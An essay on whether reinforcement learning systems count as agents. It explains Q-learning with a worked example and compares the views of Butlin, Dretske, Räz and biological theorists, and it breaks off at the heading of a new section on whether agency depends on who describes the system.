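# Whether reinforcement learning agents are agents, and who is responsible for what they do

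## What a reinforcement learning agent is and how it differs from a classifier

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used it to build programs that play board games and video games, controllers for robots and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They call any system of this kind an "agent", but do not usually use that word for a classifier, which assigns an input to a category, such as a spam filter or a program that labels photographs. This convention is mostly harmless among engineers, but philosophers and lawyers also use the word "agent" for something that acts and that people sometimes blame for what it does, and some agents can bind other people to contracts. So it matters whether an RL system is an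 agent in these senses and, if it is, what that implies about who is responsible for the harm it causes.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the contrast with two neural networks from the 2010s. AlexNet (2012) takes in a photograph and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories, including "panda". DQN (2015) takes in the pixels of an Atari video game and outputs a joystick move, and it reached human-level scores. Both networks start out useless and improve with feedback. At each step, both do roughly the same thing, turning an array of pixels into a choice from a fixed menu. Someone who saw only one step of each would struggle to say which one to call an agent. They differ in how training shapes the steps and in how each step affects the next.

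### Learning from labelled examples

AlexNet's developers used supervised learning, which means training on examples that each come with the correct output. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give the standard formal picture. The training set consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input (a photograph) and $y_i$ the right answer for it (its label). The inputs come from some fixed probability distribution $D(x)$. The algorithm searches for a function $h$ whose answers match the right ones, and a loss function $L(y, h(x))$ measures the mismatch. For classification the simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The goal is to make the expected loss as small as possible:

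$$\sum_x D(x)\, L(y, h(x))$$

Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so the algorithm minimises the average loss on the training examples instead.

AlexNet takes in a photograph and outputs a probability for each possible label. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the correct label gets a higher probability next time. The network's answer doesn't affect which photograph it gets next.

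### States, actions, rewards and return

In RL, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which can include parts of the agent's own body, as Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning*. At each time step the agent receives a state, which is the information it gets about its current situation, and selects an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. For DQN, the state is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the change in the game score. When the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, mathematicians call the set-up a Markov decision process.

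The rule by which the system selects an action in each state is its policy. A policy may involve chance, and it may involve a search through possible futures. A run from a starting state to an end, such as one game, is an episode. The quantity that counts is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

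The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and when $\gamma$ is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, RL methods are designed to find a policy with the highest expected return. This is the aim of the training procedure, and whether the resulting policy itself pursues reward in any sense is a separate question.

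Reward differs from value. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state, if the system follows a certain policy afterwards. Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Much of RL consists of methods for estimating value from reward.

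One number per step may not be able to express every purpose. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. The paper cites a proof that a reward function can represent a set of preferences over outcomes only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes. Anyone who thinks that happiness and justice are sometimes incomparable has a purpose that no reward function of this kind can express. So a designer who writes a reward function has already made some choices about what the purpose can be.

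### Q-learning on a two-step problem

Q-learning is one of the oldest RL algorithms still in wide use, and DQN is a version of it with a neural network attached. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe a system that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After taking an action, receiving reward $R$ and arriving in a new state $s'$, it revises the estimate:

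$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action available in the new state. The whole bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the update closes. Haas borrows a comparison with weather forecasting. A forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather on Monday could wait until Saturday to correct her prediction, or she could correct it on Tuesday using Tuesday's prediction for Saturday. Q-learning likewise corrects earlier estimates using later ones, without waiting for the final outcome.

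In a problem small enough to work by hand, an agent in state 1 can choose between two actions. "Take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2, where the only action, "open", gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0.

On the first pass the system waits. The reward is 0 and the estimated value of state 2 is still 0, so the value of "wait" stays at 0. Then it opens and receives 10, and the value of "open" moves halfway from 0 to 10, which is 5. On the second pass it waits again. The reward is again 0, but state 2 now has an estimated value of 5, so the update for "wait" is $0 + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0) = 2.25$. Further passes continue the same way:

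| Passes along wait–open | Value of "open" | Value of "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 6.19 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8.90 |

The value of "wait" converges on 9, the discounted value of the 10 that follows it. "Take" can never be worth more than 1, so two passes are enough to put "wait" ahead. Waiting itself earns no reward. All its value is instrumental, meaning that it comes from what the output makes possible later, and the system passes that value back from state 2 to state 1.

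Learning can go wrong in this example if the system tries "take" first. The value of "take" rises to 0.5 while "wait" stays at 0, and a system that always picks the action with the highest estimate will take the reward of 1 in every later episode. To avoid this, it needs to explore by sometimes selecting actions that currently look worse. Watkins and Dayan prove that the estimates converge on the true optimal values with probability 1 if the system keeps trying every action in every state without end, the rewards are bounded, each state and action has a separate table entry, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. (The example's constant rate of 0.5 breaks the last condition, but this does no harm because nothing in the example is random.) They warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without the table. DQN replaces the table with a network, so it lacks that guarantee.

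### Three differences

Feedback in reinforcement learning scores an output without identifying the correct one. Barto and Dietterich compare it to looking for mobile phone reception by walking around and watching the signal bars. The bars show how good the signal is at the present spot, but not where to go or whether a better spot exists. The learner therefore has to explore, because it can find out which of two alternatives is better only by examining both. A classifier trained on labelled photographs doesn't have to do this, since each label gives the correct answer. To turn take-or-wait into a supervised task, somebody would have to supply the pairs "state 1: wait" and "state 2: open", and that person would already have solved the problem.

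The second difference is that an RL system's outputs change its later inputs. DQN's joystick moves alter the next screen it receives, whereas AlexNet's answer "panda" has no effect on the next photograph. This also happens during training, so an RL system partly determines which situations it learns from, while supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution of inputs. A system stuck on "take" never reaches state 2 and so collects no evidence about it.

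Finally, a reinforcement learning agent's success is measured over an episode. On its own step, "wait" earns 0 and "take" earns 1, so "wait" is the right choice only when the whole episode is counted. AlexNet's performance, by contrast, is just the sum of its separate answers, and it never gives a worse answer in order to do better on a later one.

These differences usually occur together, but not always, so knowing that a system was trained by RL is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. Barto and Dietterich note that any supervised task can be converted into an RL task by turning small losses into large rewards. For example, AlexNet could receive a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, without ever seeing the label. It would then learn from reward, by trial and error, but its answers would still not affect which photographs it sees next, and every episode would be one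 step long. The same is true of the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a system repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine levers and learns which pays best. Its choices do not change the situation it faces next. The reverse conversion is not generally possible, because an RL task does not come with correct outputs to copy. Butlin bases his case for calling RL systems agents on their sensitivity to the consequences of their outputs, and he accordingly says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents.

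### Stored values and searched futures

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it stores the learned value of actions but no record of where they lead. Watkins and Dayan describe it as learning to act well without having to build a map of its domain. After ten passes through take-or-wait, its table records that "wait" is worth about 8.9 but not that it leads to state 2.

A model-based system does learn the map, and uses it to search ahead. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm from 2002 that keeps one table of the state each action leads to and another of the reward to expect in each state. To select an action, it works through the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed number of steps and picks the first action of the most rewarding one. After one pass along wait–open and one try of "take", such a system can already compute that waiting is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. It also adjusts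 faster. If "open" stopped producing a reward, a model-based system would stop waiting as soon as its reward table reflected the change. A Q-learning system would keep waiting for several episodes while its falling estimate for "open" in state 2 gradually lowered its estimate for waiting.

A third method, Monte Carlo control, plays out whole episodes, averages the returns that followed each action in each state, and shifts the policy towards the actions with the better averages. It doesn't keep a map or pass estimates back one step at a time. It would also prefer "wait", because the total includes the 10. The boundaries between these families are less clear than the names suggest. Abel and colleagues complain that the field struggles to define "model-based" and "model-free" precisely, though some precise definitions exist. Still, the rough distinction matters for later questions about reasons,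 because a system that represents what its action will lead to looks, on the face of it, more like something that acts *because of* the outcome.

### Frozen policies and continuing learning

Engineers often train an RL system until it performs well enough, then stop the learning and run it with a fixed policy. The system still responds to its situation. A frozen DQN, for example, will dodge a missile in a position it has never encountered. But rewards no longer change the policy, so the system keeps what it learned, including any mistakes. The take-or-wait system will always wait if it is frozen after two passes along wait–open, but it will always take the 1 if it is frozen after a single try of "take".

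Abel and colleagues call this habit of finding a solution and then stopping one of the field's "dogmas", and want researchers to pay more attention to systems that keep adapting. But a system that keeps learning can lose skills it already has. When DQN's developers trained it on one Atari game and then on another, it lost its ability to play the first.

Whether a system keeps learning after release also matters for responsibility. If its policy is frozen, the developer (whoever trains the system) can at least in principle test the same policy that will run. Not all RL systems keep learning after release, but one that does may end up with a policy nobody tested, shaped by what happened where the deployer (whoever puts it to work) installed it.

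### Language models that carry out tasks

Many of the systems that companies now sell as "AI agents" are language models, which are trained first much as a classifier is and later by reinforcement learning. The first stage resembles AlexNet's training. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights accordingly. Butlin observes that the model's outputs during this stage do not affect its later inputs.

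RL comes afterwards, in two forms that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formally distinguish in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In the older form, the model receives a prompt, writes one response, and gets a score that reflects human preferences, and the episode ends. They call this a "degenerate" decision process because it has a horizon of one step and the only thing to maximise is the expected score of that response. *Turn-PPO* (2025) similarly notes that reasoning tasks a model answers in a single pass can be framed as a bandit problem. Judged by the three differences, then, a chatbot tuned only in this way is closer to the reward-trained AlexNet than to DQN.

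In the newer form, the model works through many steps. It can search the web, run code or send a command to a program, and the result becomes part of its next input. Training now maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards over the whole sequence, as in an Atari game. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from a text adventure in which the model outputs "go south" and the environment returns a reward and a message that the model is in front of a garden. What counts as one action is partly the engineers' choice. Earlier systems often treated each token (a word or fragment of a word) as a separate step, while *Turn-PPO* treats everything the model writes in a turn as a single action. In the set-up that *SAPO* (2026) describes, the model writes some reasoning and then a command, and only the command reaches the environment.

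Reward in these tasks often arrives only at the end, as *SAPO* notes, so training has to solve the take-or-wait problem on a much larger scale. Opening the right file at step 3 brings no reward by itself, but it matters because the program runs at step 40. Deciding what to reward is also difficult. Tests can check a program, but many realistic requests have no such check. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by breaking the desired behaviour in each turn into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria and rewarding the model for meeting them.

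So the question about RL agents also applies to today's AI agents, though much of what these systems can do comes from learning to predict text, and how much RL has changed them varies by product. They can also adapt within a task without further training. A language model with frozen weights can behave differently at step 40 than at step 3 because its input now includes its own earlier outputs and the replies to them.

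### Three senses of "agent"

In reinforcement learning, "agent" means little more than whatever selects the actions, and Watkins and Dayan describe it simply as a controller. Abel and colleagues point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process and its variants, but no standard model of the agent. Q-learning is one way to build an agent, but it doesn't define what an agent is in general. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make the same criticism and look to evolution and the origin of life for a theory of the agent. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent even more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement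 Learning* (2023) accepts that, by this definition, the text-suggestion feature on a phone keyboard is as much an agent as a humanoid robot. A classifier with a camera and a screen would presumably qualify too, so people who say AlexNet is not an agent must mean something else by the word.

Philosophers distinguish agents, which act, from things that merely have effects. A glacier carves out a valley without acting. The heart is a harder case because it has a function that it can perform well or badly, but as Butlin says, it is not an agent either. Much of the philosophical literature concerns human agency, which includes planning and reconsideration. The issue for RL is minimal agency, or whatever separates the simplest agents from things that are not agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that drawing a single line is the best way to think about agency. They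 describe it as a profile of capacities, such as representation, planning, learning and autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. On this view, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has limited agency rather than none. Even so, they report that image classifiers are not typically considered agents because they only predict and categorise.

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with authority to change the principal's legal position. If a gallery sends a buyer to an auction, her winning bid commits the gallery to pay. She is an agent because of her relation to the gallery, and would be one even if she only followed a price list without thinking for herself. Someone painting her own kitchen is an agent to a philosopher but acts for no principal. DQN is an agent to a computer scientist, but it also acts for no principal, and it may or may not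 act at all in the philosopher's sense. The phrase "AI agent" makes it easy to confuse the three senses. Software that books flights for a customer may well be an agent in the RL sense, and it also looks very much like something that acts, and does so on somebody's behalf. But the engineers' use of the word doesn't settle whether the software is an agent in the philosopher's or the lawyer's sense.

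## Whether learning from consequences is enough for agency

Philosophers of agency have mostly taken human intentional action as their model. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie points out that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Theories of minimal agency instead start with what the simplest agents have that a heart or a thermostat lacks.

Butlin begins with the idea that an agent's activity can go well or badly, which rules out glaciers. This is not enough for agency, because a heart can also do badly, but it does so as part of an animal, and only the animal has goals. A thermostat is a little harder to dismiss, because it senses the temperature and turns on the heating, which changes what it senses next, and it can do this badly. But its makers fixed in advance how it responds to a cold room, and nothing that happens in the room will change that. An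 agent therefore seems to need a standard of success that is in some sense its own, and the dispute is about which sense. One answer is that the system must have learned to behave as it does.

### Dretske's bird

That answer comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. As Butlin sets out the theory, a piece of behaviour B is an action when three conditions hold:

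1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system goes into a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. With experience, that state comes to trigger pecking, so the bird eats red pellets selectively. Before the bird learned this, the state only carried information about pellets. Afterwards the bird uses it as an indicator of them, and Dretske takes this to mean that the state represents a red pellet, or even that the bird believes one is there.

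The third condition is meant to make the content of the thought matter. When the bird has learned to peck, the link between its visual state and red pellets helped bring the pecking about. If a surgeon had wired the same state to the pecking muscles at random, the bird would peck in the same way, but that link would have played no part.

Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing is not a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. Butlin objects that the theory counts too many machines as agents. After training, the image classifier AlexNet has a pattern of internal activity that correlates with pictures of pandas. The pattern causes the output "panda", and it does so because of the correlation, since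 training tends to preserve weights that connect the pattern to that output. AlexNet therefore meets all three of the theory's conditions, even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

This is an appeal to intuition, and a follower of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is a very simple agent. But that would make every trained spam filter an agent too, and the theory would no longer distinguish the systems that engineers call agents from other systems.

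### The instrumental view

Butlin's repair is to keep the learning requirement and restrict the kind of learning that counts. On what he calls the instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if:

1. some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, because of a process that includes learning; and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment.

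AlexNet meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, because its answers don't affect its later inputs. Even if answering "panda" changed the next photograph, the training procedure would not account for this, because it compares each answer only with the label for that photograph. DQN, which plays Atari games, meets both conditions, because Q-learning credits a joystick move with the rewards that the move later makes available.

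The view requires a system to learn to produce an output *because* the output helps over the episode. Butlin warns against reading this as two separate requirements, learning and usefulness over several steps. A robot programmed to run efficiently through one particular maze meets only the second, since its turns are useful later on but it has learned nothing. AlexNet meets only the first, because it has learned a great deal but none of its outputs is useful for a later one. Even a system that meets both can fall short, as the case of the mimic below is meant to show.

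### From a function to a goal

Butlin also thinks that this kind of history explains where an agent's standard of success comes from. He borrows the idea from the philosophy of biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to the selected-effects theory, a mainstream view in that field, this is because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts helping their owners by pumping blood. That history sets a standard for hearts, by which one that thumps loudly but pumps weakly is malfunctioning.

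An effect can keep a thing in existence without being its function. If a gas hose leaks and the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it, the leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that create functions instead of looking for one general formula. Natural selection and learning from feedback are two such processes. Both preserve features because of their effects and can build up complicated adaptations that reliably bring about a result.

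On this account, combinations of weights in AlexNet can have functions. Training preserved a certain combination because it produced "panda" in response to pandas, so doing that is its function. A goal requires more. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes the next input as well as the reward. The system stores information about what tends to follow its outputs, and it changes according to rules that usually make greater reward more likely. An individual output can then be explained by what outputs like it lead to. For example, DQN moves left in a given position because moving left in such positions tends to raise the score later. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because the whole system, rather than any one weight or layer, plays through the episode.

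Butlin says that this is only one sense of "goal". It doesn't require having anything in mind, and it isn't what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. He also intends it to match his account of agency exactly, so that all and only agents have goals. This limits how much support either account can give the other, since someone who thinks AlexNet has the goal of labelling photographs correctly will reject both. He proposes testing the account of agency independently, by checking whether it classes most animals as agents and most other organisms, populations and organs as non-agents, but he doesn't carry out the test.

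### The hard cases

Most of the interest of the view lies in how it sorts systems that are neither plain classifiers nor plain game players.

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | Learning passes credit for later rewards back to earlier outputs |
| Monte Carlo control | Yes | Learning favours outputs with a high total reward after them |
| R-Max (model-based) | Yes | It learns where actions lead and looks several steps ahead |
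| Planner given its model | No | It looks ahead but has learned nothing |
| Multi-armed bandit solver | Generally no | Its choices do not change the situation it faces next |
| Robot programmed for one maze | No | The programmer supplied the route |
| RL policy frozen after training | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| Supervised mimic of an RL policy | No | Its own training took no account of consequences |
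| Language model trained only to predict text | No | In training, its outputs did not affect its inputs |
| Language model after RL | Yes, with a qualification | Training rewards words for how the whole response turns out |

Monte Carlo control is the least obvious case that Butlin counts as agency, because the system never records which state an action leads to. Butlin includes it because that state still affects the total reward that follows, and the system learns from those totals. Information about consequences therefore influences the learning, even though the system doesn't represent those consequences.

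A planner's programmer provides its map of the environment, and Butlin says that planners have little autonomy. Yet a planner could search twenty moves ahead, while a Q-learning system looks up values in a table without searching. On his view, then, agency does not rise with the amount of reasoning a system does before it acts.

Butlin's verdict on bandit solvers is the most open to dispute. Pulling a lever doesn't change the levers available to a bandit solver, but it may pull an unfamiliar one partly to learn how well it pays, which helps it choose better later. This seems to give the pull a kind of instrumental value. Butlin would presumably reply that the pull changes what the system has learned but not its environment, and that his condition concerns effects on later inputs. His verdict is qualified by the word "generally", so it may allow exceptions.

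Dretske's bird raises a similar problem. In Dretske's example, the bird sees red, pecks and gets a pleasant taste, all within a single step. Real birds also learn over longer sequences, so they would still count as agents, but a machine that learned only what the example describes would be much closer to a bandit solver than to DQN. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) counts a small RL system as an agent in a thin sense. The system is the defender in an "invasion game", where an attacker shows a left or right arrow and then moves one step, and the defender has to block it by moving to the same place. The defender starts with no information about what the arrows mean and learns this from reward. Its blocks don't seem to affect which arrow comes next, so on Butlin's view it would probably not be an agent. If Räz is right, learning from reward is enough by itself and Butlin asks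 for too much.

Frozen policies raise the question of when a system counts as an agent. If an agent is anything with the *capacity* to learn from consequences, an untrained system making random moves is already an agent, and it stops being one when its engineers switch the learning off. Butlin sees some attraction in this view but prefers to start from actions, since not everything an agent outputs is an action. An output is an action if the right kind of learning explains it. RL systems therefore become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do, and they remain agents after freezing. For example, a system first waits in the take-or-wait problem by chance. A few passes later it waits because waiting led to the reward of 10 before, and that is still the explanation if an engineer then stops the learning.

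### Language models and language agents

Butlin says that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent. When such a model extends a prompt by several hundred words, each word it produces joins the input for the next, so its outputs do affect its inputs. But training it to predict the next word did not teach it to exploit this.

Some translation programs come closer, because they compare several possible sentences before producing one (beam search). Butlin still excludes them because their output is the whole sentence, and they don't select it for its effect on any later input. He describes a hypothetical chatbot that would qualify. It predicts how a user would respond to each thing it might write, evaluates the conversations that could follow, and chooses its words accordingly. Text prediction already supplies the first of these abilities, but not the evaluation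 or a way to use it in choosing.

Reinforcement learning can supply both. Models are now trained over many steps of searching, running code and reading the results. This training appears to meet the requirements of the instrumental view straightforwardly, since the model's commands change what it reads next and the reward depends on the whole sequence.

The older kind of RL training, in which a chatbot writes one response and receives one score, is harder to classify. If the response counts as a single output, this is a bandit problem. Butlin discusses the case in a later paper, *The Agency in Language Agents*, which PhilArchive lists as forthcoming in *Inquiry*. According to lecture slides on the paper, titled *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he concludes, with qualifications, that such chatbots are agents. They are sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, although their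 training scores single responses and not conversations. So a chatbot trained this way may choose an opening word because of the sentence it allows, but its training gives it no reason to choose a reply because of its effect on a later turn.

One might worry that this makes agency depend on whether engineers choose to call the response one action or five hundred. But the choice of label often makes no difference to the training. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

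$$P(\text{response}) = P(t_1)\times P(t_2 \mid t_1)\times \cdots \times P(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

Training makes a high-scoring response more likely by adjusting the individual token choices, and in the simplest methods each choice gets credit for the final score. This is close to Monte Carlo control, which Butlin counts as sufficient for agency.

The later paper is mainly about language agents, which are language models wrapped in software that gives them a memory and a way to act, and repeatedly queries them in a loop. According to the slides, its criterion is that an entity is an agent if and only if it can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. A system has this sensitivity if information about goals leads it to change itself in ways that raise its chances of serving those goals over several steps. A single lucky change doesn't count, and neither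 does behaviour that comes entirely from the designer's knowledge.

This formulation allows for learning that doesn't change the model's weights. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. At every step, the software gives the model a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, asks what the character should do next, and stores what happens. The model also periodically draws general conclusions from the memories, and the software stores these too. One character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited others, collected their suggestions and coordinated the event. Butlin accepts that these characters are agents, because memory, reflection and explicit goals together let them learn systematically which outputs are useful. He is even more confident about Reflexion, a design in which the system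 evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones. A basic chatbot without fine-tuning is a borderline case, and its status depends on whether it adapts to the text in its prompt systematically enough to count as learning.

A model that fails the test by itself can therefore be part of a larger system that passes it. The agent is then the whole system of model, memory and loop, which matters when identifying exactly what acted.

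Something can be an agent in this sense without having desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that a wide range of philosophical theories imply that language agents can have both beliefs and desires. The Smallville characters, for instance, store sentences that specify what they have observed and what they want. According to the slides, Butlin responds with a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds, though he sees nothing good about doing so. That state steers his behaviour like a goal, but it hardly seems to be a desire. Butlin thinks genuine desires must also figure in practical reasoning and come from processes that tend to make a creature's desires fit together. The Smallville characters fail the last requirement, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters never revise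 them through reflection.

Other writers doubt that language agents are coherent enough to be ordinary agents. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to the assumption that these systems can sustain coherent goals and adapt across contexts. In their view, language agents inherit hallucination, unpredictability and other structural problems from the models inside them. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues more generally that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent. These objections are strongest against the claim that a language agent reliably pursues one goal. They are weaker against the claim that it has minimal agency, which doesn't require a system to pursue its goals reliably. For example, a DQN that loses every game in its first week of training is already learning from consequences.

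### Whether history matters if behaviour is the same

On Butlin's view, two systems can behave identically in every situation even though only one is an agent. Suppose one system learns by Q-learning to wait and then collect the reward of 10, and its engineers then freeze it. They train a second system, the mimic, on the labelled pairs "state 1: wait" and "state 2: open". Both systems now always wait and then open. People sometimes use the mimic to argue that reinforcement learning cannot be necessary for agency, because supervised learning can reproduce the behaviour of any RL system whose policy is known.

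Butlin replies that the explanations differ. The Q-learning system waits because waiting led to reward, while the mimic waits because that was the response in its training examples. Consequences figure in the explanation of the mimic's behaviour only through whoever, or whatever, produced those examples. He calls talk of instrumental value in the mimic's case "merely an interpretative gloss" on the function it was trained to copy.

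This seems right as a description of the two training processes, but it is less clear that the difference should decide which systems are agents. If an engineer copies the Q-learning system's table onto a second computer, the copy is presumably still an agent, since the original learning still explains what is in the table. If she instead records the system's choices and trains a new system on the record, the new system is not an agent on this view. Yet in both cases learning from consequences shaped the behaviour and then someone transferred the result. The distinction also matters in practice, because developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model trained this way on the outputs of an RL-trained system could do the same work and the same damage as the original without being an agent, unless later training or its surrounding software made it one.

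Swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult human who emerges from a swamp by chance, is an extreme case of the problem. He would behave like an ordinary person and seem to remember a childhood he never had. If agency requires a history of learning, he is not yet an agent when he first does these things. Butlin accepts this verdict as correct, though many people will find it hard to believe. The defence is that norms need a source. Nothing has selected or trained Swampman's parts, so on a historical theory his heart has no function either. A critic who accepts historical functions for hearts needs some reason to reject historical goals for people.

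The main alternative is to judge agency by what happens inside a system when it acts. *Agency as a functional kind*, published in *Mind & Language* in February 2026, argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. On this account, Swampman is an agent from the start, and so, it seems, is the planner that was given its model. A simple Q-learning system is not, because it stores only how good its actions are. Butlin objects that accounts based on present causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning when it produces an output. A defender of the modelling account can accept that neither is an agent, but this excludes DQN, one of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, and perhaps many simple animals.

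van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, keep a role for history, but they tie agency partly to the history that is accessible to the system. They conclude that language models are not yet agents. Butlin's frozen policy needs no access to its past. It is enough that the past explains what it does now.

### Whether learning is needed at all

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection to Dretske, which is that evolution and design can also connect an internal state to useful behaviour, so it is unclear why only learning should produce actions. One answer is that without the learning requirement, Dretske's theory would have to count thermostats as agents. It would also have to count the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer and which must therefore have some internal state that tracks the season. Butlin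 mentions this answer but calls it unsatisfying, because it shows only that the learning requirement leads to the conclusions people want. He suggests that agents may need some independence from the information that went into their initial design. He then accepts Dretske's requirement without arguing for it further, so this is the least defended part of his view.

Räz offers a fuller defence. He argues that an agent must control what it does, which requires that the mechanism behind its actions be its own, and that a system comes to own its mechanism by learning. On his account, people become agents only after birth, by acting on the world and noticing how it responds. A system must be influenced by past experience to count as learning, but dependence on the past alone isn't enough for control. Räz also reports that Dennett himself describes artificial agents as gradually acquiring their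 own reasons, with control passing from the designers to the system as it learns.

The idea of a handover fits RL systems well. DQN's designers chose the network, the learning rule and the reward, but not the moves. The idea fits some animals less well. If an insect hatches with a complete and flexible way of finding food, no one else controls that mechanism, even if the insect never learns anything. Evolution is not a designer that could control the mechanism, so it wouldn't help Räz to say that evolution still "owns" it.

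Butlin's formal definition is also narrower than his general idea. He first says that a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning *or selection*, but the instrumental view mentions only learning. Engineers can produce game-playing programs by evolution, keeping the versions with the highest total scores and varying them at random. No single version learns, but the selection process favours outputs for their effects over whole episodes. If such a program has a goal, then learning within the individual isn't necessary. Otherwise, Butlin needs to explain why selection can give a heart its function but cannot give a whole program a goal.

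### Accounts based on living organisms

Some theorists do not treat learning or modelling as central to agency. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue that most definitions of agency are too loose for scientific use, and propose three conditions. An agent must define its own individuality, be the source of activity in its environment, and regulate that activity in relation to norms. Their model case is the protocell, a very simple precursor of a living cell, and they think even minimal versions can qualify.

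None of the conditions mentions being alive, so they don't exclude machines by definition. But DQN does badly on the first. A cell makes and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Engineers decide where DQN stops and the Atari game begins, and DQN does nothing to maintain that boundary or the computer it runs on. It does better on activity, since its moves change the game, although it acts only when the surrounding program calls for a move. The norms condition is the most contested. DQN adjusts its play to a standard, the score, but its designers chose that standard, and DQN keeps running whether it wins or loses. A protocell's standard follows from its own existence, because some of what it does keeps it going and some doesn't. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, later applied this approach to language models such as ChatGPT, and do not class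 them as agents.

Butlin sets these biological accounts aside as more specific than his purpose requires. Butlin (2023) again holds that RL systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Each approach counts some systems as agents that the other excludes. For example, a protocell that never learns is an agent for Barandiaran and colleagues but not on the instrumental view. The approaches disagree about what makes a standard the system's own. For Butlin, the standard only has to explain, through learning, why the system does what it does, no matter who chose it. On the biological account, the system has to generate the standard by keeping itself in existence.

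The biological requirement has some force because it explains why failure matters to a bacterium but not to DQN. But it is a demanding condition for action. People pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival, and they often get those goals from parents, teachers or employers. A robot that had to find its own charger to keep running would come closer to meeting the requirement, though someone else would still have built its body and, most likely, chosen its reward.

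## Whether agency depends on who is describing the system

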